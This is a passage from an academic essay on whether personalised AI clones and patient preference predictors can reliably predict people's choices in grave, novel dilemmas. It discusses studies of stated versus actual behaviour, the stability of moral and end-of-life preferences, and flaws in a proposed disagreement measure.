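In both the mouse study and Dickinson's experiment, personality predicted real choices poorly. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person in imaginary dilemmas, but no more likely to press the real button. Their empathy and how important moral ideals were to them didn't predict whether they pressed it either. Dickinson had earlier linked dark traits such as sadism to hypothetical trolley choices, but the expected links didn't appear when bonuses were at stake. A test of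 cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to check an intuitive answer, predicted both hypothetical and real choices. Clones' records often contain a lot of personality data, as they did in the mega-study, and those data might help a clone predict what someone says about a dilemma but not what they do.

### When a model's judgements and choices come apart

A clone could also share a person's judgement but make a different decision than the person would. Two recent papers describe gaps between judgement and decision in language models that were not imitating a particular person.

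*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models on medical cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them has drunk heavily, smoked, taken drugs or eaten badly. On average, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost identical to the average of 4.42 in an earlier study of people. But most people in that study chose to give the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose to allocate it at random and said that deciding by behaviour would be unfair. Longer reasoning brought most models closer to people's judgements of responsibility but, if anything, moved their allocations further from people's.

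The models' position is coherent, since one can hold a smoker responsible for smoking and still think that hospitals should ignore it. But suppose the nurse has often said that patients are responsible for their habits, and would use that to decide who gets a kidney. A tester who compared only her views on responsibility with her clone's would find that they agreed. If her record contained nothing about allocation, the clone might still default to a lottery. Hosseini and colleagues didn't give their models personal records, so whether a clone would do this is an open question.

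Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values such as security and benevolence. The models also chose between actions, each expressing one of these values, in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit. The correlation between the models' stated values and the values expressed in their choices was 0.32. For 47 people it was 0.41, but with only ten values to correlate, that difference means little. A faithful clone would therefore have to reproduce the person's inconsistency rather than always act on her stated values.

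Different models chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues also found that models were slightly worse at picking the action that expressed a value when told to act as someone who held it than when asked which action expressed it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy fell by 3.9% on average. This is relevant to clones because they always have to act as someone else. As in the kidney cases, the answers had no real consequences, and what Huang and colleagues call action is a choice between written options.

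### A clone built mostly from talk

Suppose a clone's predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with what people say they would do, and what people say has a correlation of 0.3 with what they do. If the clone's errors are unrelated to the gap between words and deeds, its predictions will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 with people's conduct. Without that assumption, the correlation must lie within

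0.9 × 0.3 ± √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.3²))

which runs from about −0.15 to 0.69. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that close agreement with what people say can leave their conduct almost entirely open. This extends the evidential claim. A conversation test collects statements, so even one that asked about grave dilemmas would be limited by how well people's statements predict their choices.

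The upper end of that range is higher than 0.3, so a clone could in principle predict people's conduct better than their own statements do. For example, a base model trained on descriptions of the shock experiment may predict that people keep more money than they say they will. Most of the 88 people who tried to predict that result got it wrong. But that training wouldn't help the model predict which participant would keep £5 and which would keep £18.

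Some people would rather have a clone that does what they say they would do. A man who says he would spend the whole £20 to spare a stranger might be ashamed to learn that he would keep £12, and might want his clone to spend it all. That clone could be a better delegate for him, but it would not choose as he would. A developer has to decide whether to match people's stated choices or their actual ones before anyone can test the clone.

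A clone meant to match a person's conduct should be built from a record that includes their behaviour. Park and colleagues suggest supplementing people's self-reports with observed behaviour, such as a log of their everyday computer use. The nurse's messages already record some of her behaviour, because they show what she did about ventilators as well as what she thought. But they contain no decision about the implant, because nobody has offered her one before. For a novel high-stakes dilemma, a developer may have nothing better than the nurse's own prediction of what she would do.

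The developer can still ask the nurse for that prediction, but give her more detail about the situation, since detail brought imagined choices closer to real ones in the shock experiment. She could read the actual consent form, hear a recording of her brother trying to speak, and learn how long she would have to decide. None of these studies tested whether answers collected this way make a better clone.

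## Whether the person has a settled answer to match

Asking the nurse what she would do about the implant helps only if she has a settled answer. She has never faced the choice, and she might consent on Monday and refuse on Thursday. The divergence claim seems to presuppose a fact about what the person would choose, so one objection is that a clone can't get the choice wrong if no such fact exists.

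The objection is partly right, but people torn between two options have usually ruled out others. If the nurse can't decide whether to consent, a clone that consented and hid the risk to her brother's memory would still misrepresent her. "What she would choose" can also mean at least three things, and she may have a settled answer in one sense but not in another.

### Three standards for one dilemma

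One standard is the answer she gives when a surgeon stops her in a corridor and needs to know within a minute. Another is the answer she would give after time to reflect, read about the operation, and talk to people she trusts. The third is how often she would choose each option if someone asked her afresh on many different days, some hurried and some calm.

Suppose she refuses in the corridor because she can't bear the thought of her brother forgetting their mother, but would consent after two weeks of reading and talking. If someone could ask her afresh on 100 days, she would consent on 60.

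| Clone | Answer at once (refuse) | Answer after reflection (consent) | Range (consents 60% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | Matches | Fails | Fails |
| Always consents | Fails | Matches | Fails |
| Consents 60% of the time | Matches 40% of the time | Matches 60% of the time | Matches |

Any of these clones could pass or fail, depending on which standard the tester chooses. The appropriate standard depends on what the clone is for. Someone who wants to predict what she will do in the corridor needs the first answer, while someone who must act for her and has two weeks to do it would probably want the second.

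Reflection may not produce a single answer either. She might consent if she first talked to her brother's speech therapist, but refuse if she first met a family whose son no longer recognised them. Each conversation would affect how she heard the next, so a fortnight of careful reflection could lead her to either answer.

### Moral judgements a week apart

Experiments can partly show how much people's answers vary. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each sacrifice on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then did so again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed so that fewer people would remember the stories.

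Participants changed 49% of their ratings. In 14% of all ratings they switched sides, by an average of 3.56 points, which is too much to be a small shift around the midpoint of the scale. In another 11% they moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. They therefore gave the same verdict (for, against or neither) about 75% of the time. That is slightly below the 79.5% Park and colleagues found for survey questions, although the two sets of questions offered different numbers of answer options.

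Almost half of the participants (46%) never switched sides on any dilemma. That is close to the roughly 40% expected if everyone had an independent 14% chance of switching on each dilemma, so it doesn't show that half of people have settled moral views and half don't. Most people seem to waver on a few dilemmas, and wavering on most of them is rare.

When 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had changed an answer between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. This suggests that their answers varied from one occasion to the next, rather than that they had changed their minds for good. People who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. A tester who asks someone again after a week therefore learns something about the range of that person's answers, but not much about what the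 person would say after serious reflection.

Some of this instability may come from the experiment itself. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that people may not take such scenarios as seriously as real choices, and the nurse would surely think harder about her brother than participants paid $1 a round did about strangers in a story. They also found that answers to these dilemmas were about as stable as answers to other moral questionnaires. The correlation between the first two rounds was 0.66, compared with 0.46 to 0.82 in earlier studies of a questionnaire on moral values such as fairness and loyalty. The studies used different scales and different gaps between rounds, so this is only weak evidence that answers to grave dilemmas are no less stable than answers to other moral questions.

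According to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the usual methods for learning people's moral preferences for use in AI systems almost always involve surveying each person only once. With only one answer to each question, a developer can't tell a firm conviction from an answer the person would have reversed a week later.

### Preferences that people build as they choose

One explanation for the switching is that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. Slovic makes this argument in *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of research on decisions. He compares these preferences to the calls of a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

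His main evidence is an experiment with gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. When gamblers chose between them, they picked each about half the time. But when they said how much they would sell each bet for, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

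This probably happens because people start from the amount they could win when they set a price and don't adjust it enough, but focus more on the odds when they choose. It's hard to say which bet such a gambler really prefers, since the two methods should give the same result and neither is obviously the right one.

Economists tried to eliminate these reversals by offering larger payoffs and putting cash on the desk in front of participants. They finally succeeded in markets where people made the same kind of choice repeatedly, received feedback and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent. The nurse would get no such practice with the implant. She would decide once and never find out how the other choice would have turned out.

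Moral judgements can reverse in the same way as choices between bets. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants in total, in which people's judgement of which of two actions in a sacrificial dilemma was more moral could reverse depending on how they were asked. A tester should therefore ask the nurse and her clone in exactly the same way. If she chose between consent and refusal while the clone rated each option separately, they might disagree only because of the format.

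Simon et al. (2008) conclude from their experiments that people construct preferences to suit the decision in front of them, and that these preferences don't constrain later decisions. If that holds for moral choices, even a long record of the nurse's decisions would predict the next one less well than one might expect.

This complicates premise 3, which says that in unfamiliar cases the clone relies partly on something other than the person's values, because the person might do so too. The nurse's answer could depend on how well she slept, who spoke to her last and how the surgeon phrased the question, while the clone's depends on the base model's defaults. A clone could have all of her values and still construct a different answer from them. A defender of the premise can reply that she will live with her answer and can revise it as she learns more. That is a reason to let her decide, but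 it doesn't show that she had an answer beforehand.

### Choices near the end of life

Research on medical treatment comes closer to grave personal decisions, because patients say what care they would want at the end of life. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that asked people about these preferences more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Preferences to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive one. Seriously ill patients also had more stable preferences than older people without serious illnesses, perhaps because the question was more familiar to them. If so, people would be least settled on the novel dilemmas that the divergence claim is about.

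A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is less reassuring. It covered 25 later studies of 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, at least half the patients changed their preferences or their broader goals, such as living longer or being comfortable. Studies found more change when patients were asked more often.

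The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because they count different things. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if she changes any answer at least once. Suppose every patient has a 15% chance of changing her answer between one interview and the next. Then 15% of patients would count as unstable in a study with two interviews, and 62% would in a study with seven, the most in any study that Murali and colleagues included.

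Some changes are also sensible. Several of the studies found that patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences. A woman might want every treatment while she believes she can recover, then only comfort once she learns that she can't. She hasn't contradicted herself, and a faithful clone should make the same change when it receives the same news. To measure how much someone disagrees with herself, a tester has to make sure she has the same facts both times.

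One smaller study suggests that people may be least consistent about the gravest questions. For *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers repeatedly asked frail older people over 24 weeks how important various goals of care were to them. Only 61% gave a stable answer about extending their life, compared with at least 80% for each of the other five goals, which included being comfortable and staying independent. Only about 60 people answered each question often enough to be included, and they were recovering from an illness, so their circumstances were changing too. But if the pattern is general, clones will disagree with people more often on grave dilemmas because people's own answers to them are less stable.

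### Subtracting the person's own inconsistency

Excess disagreement is meant to correct for this. It is the clone's rate of disagreement with the person minus the person's rate of disagreement with herself. In a hypothetical study, a tester gives people and their clones some everyday questions and some grave dilemmas, then asks the people everything again two weeks later.

| | Everyday questions | Grave dilemmas |
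|---|---|---|
| Clone disagrees with person | 25% | 45% |
| Person disagrees with herself | 20% | 40% |
| Excess disagreement | 5 points | 5 points |

The clones' disagreement with people rises by 20 percentage points in the first row, but people's disagreement with themselves rises by the same amount, so the excess stays at 5 points. The divergence claim would therefore be false in this study, although someone who looked only at the first row would conclude that clones fail where it matters most. If people had disagreed with themselves on only 20% of the dilemmas, the excess there would have been 25 points, which would have strongly supported the claim.

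The self-disagreement rate can be too low or too high. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes them look more settled than they are and increases the excess. Careless answers make people look less settled than they are and reduce the excess.

### When the measure rewards the wrong clone

A more serious flaw of excess disagreement is that it can make a clone seem to match a person better than she matches herself. Suppose the nurse consents to some procedure 70% of the time. If someone asks her twice and her answers are independent, she will give different answers 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). A clone that always consents disagrees with her only when she refuses, which is 30% of the time, so its excess disagreement is −12 points.

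A clone that consented 70% of the time, exactly as she does, would disagree with her 42% of the time and have an excess of 0. The measure therefore prefers the clone that has removed her doubts to the one that has copied them. In general, if she picks an option with probability p and her clone picks it with probability q, the excess is

(q − p)(1 − 2p)

At p = 0.5, this is zero for any value of q. If the nurse is evenly torn, a clone that always consents, one that always refuses and one that tosses a coin all receive a perfect score.

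This can hide the pattern the divergence claim predicts. Suppose people choose their usual answer 95% of the time on everyday questions and 75% of the time on dilemmas, and their clones always give the usual answer. Excess disagreement is −4.5 points on everyday questions and −12.5 on dilemmas. The clones seem to do better on the dilemmas, even though they misrepresent people's doubts most there. This effect is especially likely with clones running at a temperature of zero, which always pick the most probable answer.

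A tester can fix this by also asking the clone twice, with its usual random settings, and subtracting the average of the person's and the clone's self-disagreement rates instead of the person's alone. For a choice between two options, the result is (p − q)², which is zero only when the clone picks each option as often as the person does. For the clone that always consents, it is 0.30 − (0.42 + 0)/2 = 0.09. This version penalises a clone for false certainty, which makes sense only if a clone should be as uncertain as the person.

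### Should a clone copy indecision?

Brunet thinks that, at least over long periods, a clone should be tested on whether its choice is one the person could credibly have made. He considers it a mistake to score the clone against what she actually did six months later, because she might not have done the same thing again. He compares a person to the weather, which nobody can forecast for a particular day next year, although climate scientists can say how likely rain is in a given month. Similarly, a clone can't track everything the person will do over the years, but it might keep what he calls her climate, so that the two have the "same climate, different weather".

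He defines climate as P(response | history, context), the probability of each response given what has happened to the person and the situation she is in. To match it, a clone must get more than the overall frequency right. Suppose the nurse would consent to the implant 90% of the time after a visit to her brother and 30% of the time after a night shift, and the two situations are equally common. She consents 60% of the time overall. A clone that consents 60% of the time in both situations matches her overall rate but not the way her answer depends on the situation.

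The proposal works well for choices that come up repeatedly. If the nurse had to decide 100 borderline cases about who gets the last bed on the ward, she might favour the younger patient in 70 and the sicker one in 30. A clone that always made her more common choice would favour the younger patient in all 100. It would have a 70% chance of matching her on any one case, compared with 58% for a clone that copied her proportions, but 30 sicker patients would lose beds she would have given them.

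It works less well for the implant, because somebody will make that decision only once. A clone that copied the nurse's indecision would consent with 60% probability and otherwise refuse, so chance would determine whether her brother kept his memories. That doesn't represent her well. She is torn because she cares deeply about both outcomes, and someone in that state rarely wants a stranger to toss a coin for her. She would be more likely to ask for another week or ring her mother. A clone that matched her full range of responses would therefore sometimes put off the decision, but a tester who allowed only "consent" or "refuse" would never see this.

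The source of the variation also matters. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that tiredness, passing emotions or a question's wording might explain why people's judgements change, though they didn't test this. If the nurse refuses after night shifts only because she is exhausted, a perfect imitation would include those refusals. She would probably prefer a representative that left them out, just as she wouldn't want a colleague to copy her mistakes with drug doses. But if she wavers because her brother's speech and his memories both matter enormously to her, a clone that always gave one confident answer would hide something important about her.

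For a single grave choice, the clone could state its uncertainty and let someone else decide. It could say, with about 60% confidence, that she would consent, and add that her main fear was that he would forget their mother. Her family would learn more from this than from a random answer or a firm one. But to check whether the 60% was accurate, a tester would have to know the range of answers she might give.

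Brunet accepts that nobody can observe all the ways a person might have responded, and that a tester has to estimate them from a few repetitions and a model. Even if the nurse answered ten times and consented in six, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate would run from 31% to 83%, so she might lean clearly towards refusal or strongly towards consent. The ten answers also wouldn't be independent, because by the second time she would already have thought about the implant and given an answer, and the dilemma would no longer be novel to her.

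## Decisions made for someone who cannot be asked

Someone may need a decision from the nurse when she can't give one answer, let alone ten. According to premise 4, novel high-stakes dilemmas are the cases in which it matters most who decides. A simple way to check this is to work out what a clone's mistakes would cost her:

expected loss = number of decisions × disagreement rate × cost of a wrong choice

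Suppose a woman's AI clone makes 1,000 routine choices for her, such as which shifts to swap, and 5% of them differ from what she would have chosen. If each wrong choice does one unit of harm, the expected harm is 50 units. The clone also makes one grave choice, with a 40% chance of choosing differently from her and 1,000 units of harm if it does. The expected harm from that choice is 400 units, eight times the total from the routine ones.

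Even if the clone disagreed with her on only 5% of grave choices, her expected loss from that one choice would be 50, as much as from the other thousand combined. Premise 4 can therefore be true even if the divergence claim is false. The premise is mainly about stakes. Novelty matters only if clones disagree with the people they represent more often on novel dilemmas, so if the clone were equally reliable about ventilators and implants, who decided about the ventilator would matter just as much as who decided about the implant.

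The loss from a wrong choice is easy to overestimate, though. It is the difference in value, by the nurse's own standards, between the option she would have chosen and the one she got. Her brother's speech and his memories may each be worth about 1,000 points to her, but if she prefers one outcome to the other by only 20, a 40% chance of getting the wrong one is an expected loss of 8. People are hardest to predict when they are nearly indifferent, so high disagreement rates may often go with small losses. This doesn't help someone who is torn because she knows too little about the options, since she may later care a great deal about which one she got.

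### Referring the choice to the person

Like the consultant's clone described earlier, a clone can refer grave choices to the person instead of making them itself. If interrupting the nurse counts as a loss of 2, her clone should ask whenever the expected loss from deciding alone, which is the disagreement rate times the loss from a wrong choice, is more than 2. That expected loss is 0.05 for a shift swap and 400 for the grave choice, so the clone would ask only about the grave choice, and her total expected loss would fall from 450 to 52.

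The clone can refer a grave choice only if it recognises that the choice is grave. If it missed one in ten, the expected loss from those misses would be 40 per grave choice. Letting the clone ask only when it is unsure what she would want is also risky, because it would not ask when it was confident but wrong. A rule based on the stakes, such as "always ask about surgery", avoids that problem.

Referral fails when the person lacks the capacity to decide, is out of reach, has died or has too little time. The nurse might be on a ship without a signal when the surgeon rings, or her relatives might have to decide whether to donate her organs. These problems can coincide. *Patient preference predictors revisited* uses neurological intensive care as its case study, because patients with severe brain injuries can't decide for themselves and doctors often can't wait.

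When there is no time to ask a person or she can't be reached, the clone can sometimes choose whatever keeps both options open. Doctors can start a ventilator and withdraw it once they reach her, but they can't undo a decision to let her die. Incapacity can be temporary too, but often it isn't. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to make a key decision when doctors need one.

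### Predicting what a patient would want

Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of standards for such cases. Doctors and relatives should first follow what the patient said while she had capacity, ideally in an advance directive, a document with instructions for her future care. If she left no instructions, her surrogate, usually a relative, should make the choice she would have made, which ethicists call substituted judgement. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the surrogate should choose whatever is best for her.

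Many patients have no advance directive, and a directive often fails to cover the situation that arises. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, attitudes and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want. Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the estimate: as an aid to discussion, as a default that a surrogate could overrule, or as a stronger default that doctors would follow unless they had compelling reasons to think it went against the patient's values.

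Critics objected that a prediction from someone's age, religion and education ignores her own reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalised version, the P4, which is a personal AI clone for medical decisions. Developers would fine-tune a language model on the patient's emails, posts, health records and answers to questions about treatment, and might add information from her relatives. The P4 would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain she would be.

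As evidence that this is feasible, Earp and colleagues cite the Dennett experiment and a model fine-tuned on the writings of three of them. They acknowledge that these studies didn't concern treatment preferences. A model can reproduce a philosopher's style and arguments without predicting whether he would want a feeding tube, which is the problem the evidential claim describes. They also cite models that predict film ratings and survey answers, but admit that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to life-or-death decisions.

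### How often families are right

An imperfect P4 can still be useful, because the usual alternative is a relative's guess. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical scenarios, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were correct about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

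Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. The two reviews differ on whether discussing the patient's wishes improves predictions. Shalowitz and colleagues found that it didn't, but the dementia review includes two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates did better if they had discussed the patient's preferences or listened to the patient talk about their values.

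Earp and colleagues write that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance". That sounds wrong, since tossing a coin would give 50% on a yes-or-no question, but it depends on what chance means. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered hypothetical strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they agreed 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that they would, so the two groups would have agreed about 95.1% of the time even if the surrogates had known nothing about individual patients. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over this baseline the surrogates achieved:

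kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 0 means surrogates and patients agreed no more often than expected by chance, given how common each answer was, and 1 means perfect agreement. Across four scenarios, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time on average, but kappa was never above 0.18. So surrogates can be right far more than half the time while adding little to what anyone could guess about patients in general.

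Shalowitz and colleagues found something similar using a rule that predicts a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will recover the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule is equivalent to a default answer, since it does not depend on who the patient is. It was right 78.5% of the time, while surrogates who had known the patients for years were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios.

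The rule and the husbands may still misjudge different patients. The rule is always wrong about a woman who would want treatment even in a permanent coma, while her husband might know her unusual view but be wrong about something else. A hospital that replaced husbands with the rule could be just as accurate overall but make more of its errors about patients with unusual values.

Families may also find unfamiliar questions harder. Surrogates scored 78% on these scenarios and 68% across the whole review. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest this is partly because the scenarios featured things the public knows about, such as comas and resuscitation. If so, a clone that does worse on novel dilemmas may have the same weakness as the relatives it would advise. The research on end-of-life preferences showed that patients' own answers also change, which limits how accurate any predictor can be.

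### Tests against people's own choices

Researchers have tested several predictors, though none of the tests below compared a system's predictions with the choices of patients who had lost capacity. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction (2025)* used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographics, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

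This is good evidence that a machine can predict a person's answer to one important question as well as a spouse can. But these models learned from other people's answers to that same question, and nobody can collect such answers for a dilemma that has never come up. The models are also conventional statistical models, not clones.

The results for language models are less clear. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted patients' choices between treatments about 70% of the time from a sample of their other choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, and adding more hardly helped. GPT-4 was more accurate when the two treatments differed more noticeably.

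Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* appears to describe an earlier stage of the same project. The study's 50 patients were synthetic, with answers derived from real people's choices about cancer care. In a later abstract, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the earlier accuracy of about 70% to data in which patients had similar preferences. They say it remains unclear whether language models can predict choices when people's preferences differ, which a clone would have to do.

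*Who Gets the Kidney? (2025)* tested this more directly. Researchers gave language models 20 examples of how a person had allocated a kidney between two patients, then asked the models to predict that person's other allocations. The examples made little or no consistent difference to the models' accuracy. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples predicted 82% of the person's choices, or 76% when the person could also decline to choose, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use. This casts doubt on the earlier suggestion that the nurse could improve her clone by adding a dozen grave dilemmas to its prompt. Training a simple model on her answers and having the clone consult it might work better, at least for dilemmas that vary in the same few ways.

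In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. NUS Medicine's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. It doesn't say how many participants there were, how similar their answers were or how the team measured agreement, so the figure can't yet be compared with the 68% for surrogates.

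Unlike the original proposal, that prototype learns people's priorities by taking them through structured scenarios, then suggests treatments and shows which values led to each suggestion. Asking people while they can still answer seems more promising than inferring their wishes from old emails.

Earp and colleagues also compare surrogates with the clones that Park and colleagues built, which they describe as about 85% accurate. They write that similar accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is the relative score discussed earlier. The raw score is about 68%, the same as the surrogates'. That score is more impressive than it looks, because the survey questions often had more than two possible answers, but the comparison doesn't show that clones predict a patient's wishes better than families do.

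### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better accuracy wouldn't save the P4. A P4 is supposed to be accurate and to base its answer on the patient's own expressed values. Her argument is that it can't do both in a way that helps:

- The patient's digital record either contains evidence that bears directly on the decision or it doesn't.
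- If it does, relatives and doctors should read that evidence, so the P4 is unnecessary.
- If it doesn't, the P4 has to rely on patterns in the general population, so it is unhelpful.

Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed for life if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier Alice had written to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A P4 might correctly report that she wouldn't want life support, but her family would learn more from the message itself. They could see that it was recent, serious and part of a long conversation. Fine-tuning discards this context, and nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to a particular message.

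Earp and colleagues published their 2026 reply to earlier critics a month before Marchegiani's paper, but some of their points apply to it too. They suggest that a P4 could give reasons for its prediction. It might cite an email in which a man said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke, and the family could then judge how much weight to give it. This would make the P4 more useful, but only if the email exists and the model quotes it correctly. Unlike a model that relies on fine-tuning alone, a system that retrieves the original messages can guarantee both.

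Marchegiani proposes a system called the Patient Preference Retriever, which searches the patient's record and presents her own statements for and against a treatment, with their dates and sources. The family decides what the statements mean. The main drawback is privacy, since relatives might read about an affair or a loss of faith that the patient had kept from them.

When the record contains nothing relevant, Marchegiani thinks the P4 is misleading as well as unhelpful, because it presents a guess about people in general as though it came from Alice. If it also writes in Alice's voice, her family may believe it because it sounds like her. *The Value Sensitivity Gap (2026)* studies how clinical language models respond to patients' stated preferences. It has the models report separately whether they acknowledged the patient's values and whether those values influenced their recommendation.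 A P4 could do the first without the second, by mentioning Alice's love of the outdoors and then recommending what it would have recommended for anyone.

Two earlier critics, Starke and Jox, also warned that a P4 might default to the most common view in its training data. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes the model. That is a reasonable answer if Alice's record contains an unusual view that the base model overrides, but it doesn't help if her record contains no view, because training on her shopping history won't add one.

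But a guess based on other people can still be useful. The simple rule did as well as surrogates without using any personal information, so a P4 that fell back on good population data might too. Marchegiani's objection shows that such a P4 would not base its answer on Alice's own values, but it doesn't show that the answer would usually be wrong. Some of the danger would disappear if the answer included a plain disclosure: "This is what most people would want, and nothing in Alice's messages suggests otherwise." Earp and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that a P4 should report its confidence, because language models' answers can sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

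The dilemma's weakest part is its assumption that evidence is either directly relevant or useless. Suppose Alice's record contains 11 independent clues, such as how she coped with a broken leg and what she said about an uncle's care, and each points to the right answer 60% of the time. No single clue would persuade anyone, but the answer most of them pointed to would be right about 75% of the time. A model might combine many weak clues better than a grieving family could. Interviews improved Park and colleagues' clones even though the interviewees hinted at far more survey answers than they stated. It is unknown whether this works for medical choices, and in the mega-study hundreds of personal answers added little on new subjects.

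Marchegiani also considers a record with conflicting evidence. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support was a sin, and she often repeated this to her family. She recently told a friend that she had begun to doubt it, but hid her doubts from her family because she feared their judgement. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the view she had expressed most often. This is a strong argument against simple fine-tuning, though a clone with the dated messages in its prompt might detect the change. Relatives would also have a problem, because they would have heard only the old view.

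Marchegiani also argues that a fine-tuned P4 would almost certainly be less accurate than the clones Park and colleagues made by putting interviews in a prompt. In their newer results, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the prompted clones, but it had also learned from other participants' answers, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning on Alice's messages alone would work.

### Whether a correct prediction is enough

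The expected-loss formula gives a perfectly accurate clone a loss of zero, even if the person never agreed to let it decide. Many philosophers think this leaves out the importance of permission. A man who takes his neighbour's car may be right that she would have lent it to him, but he still took it without asking her.

Funer and Hempeler apply this idea to medicine by drawing on Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs one makes a decision, much as someone signing a will does, whereas even an accurate prediction is only evidence of what she would have decided. The philosopher Marco Annoni similarly argues that respecting a patient's autonomy requires a specific act in which she decided something for herself. A related criticism of the P4, from a talk listed in the 2025 conference programme of the Australasian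 Association of Bioethics and Health Law, is that autonomy is valuable for more than satisfying preferences.

According to Funer and Hempeler, Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, but think that such respect comes in degrees. If Alice left no instructions, neither her sister's guess nor the P4's prediction is Alice's own decision, so Annoni's objection gives no reason to prefer the sister to the P4. The sister may have authority for other reasons, such as the law, her relationship with Alice or her accountability to others. That authority would be her own and wouldn't depend on her being right about what Alice wanted.

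It is also unclear whether a P4 should predict the patient's actual choice. Earp and colleagues say it should recommend the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values. For example, it should recommend an injection for a man who would have refused it only because he feared needles. Most people would probably agree, but someone then has to decide which refusals express a patient's values and which express only fear. The more readily a P4 sets refusals aside as fear, the weaker the case for treating its recommendations as the patient's own.

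A person could give a clone some authority in advance. Earp and colleagues want P4 use to be voluntary where possible, with each person deciding which data the P4 may use and how much weight it should have against relatives' views. Another proposal, which Funer and Hempeler also discuss, is for the P4 to draft answers for an advance directive while the patient can still accept, change or reject them. Any answer she approves becomes her own decision.

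Patients and surrogates may want different arrangements. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first once they learned that surrogates often don't know what patients want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

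Approving drafts doesn't help with a dilemma that nobody foresaw. For that, the nurse would have to authorise the clone itself, as people appoint a relative to make whatever decisions come up. This would still be self-determination, even though she couldn't know what the clone would have to decide. But if she appointed it only because it sounded like her, she would have given it authority over grave choices without good evidence of how it would make them.

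## How to test a clone on held-out dilemmas

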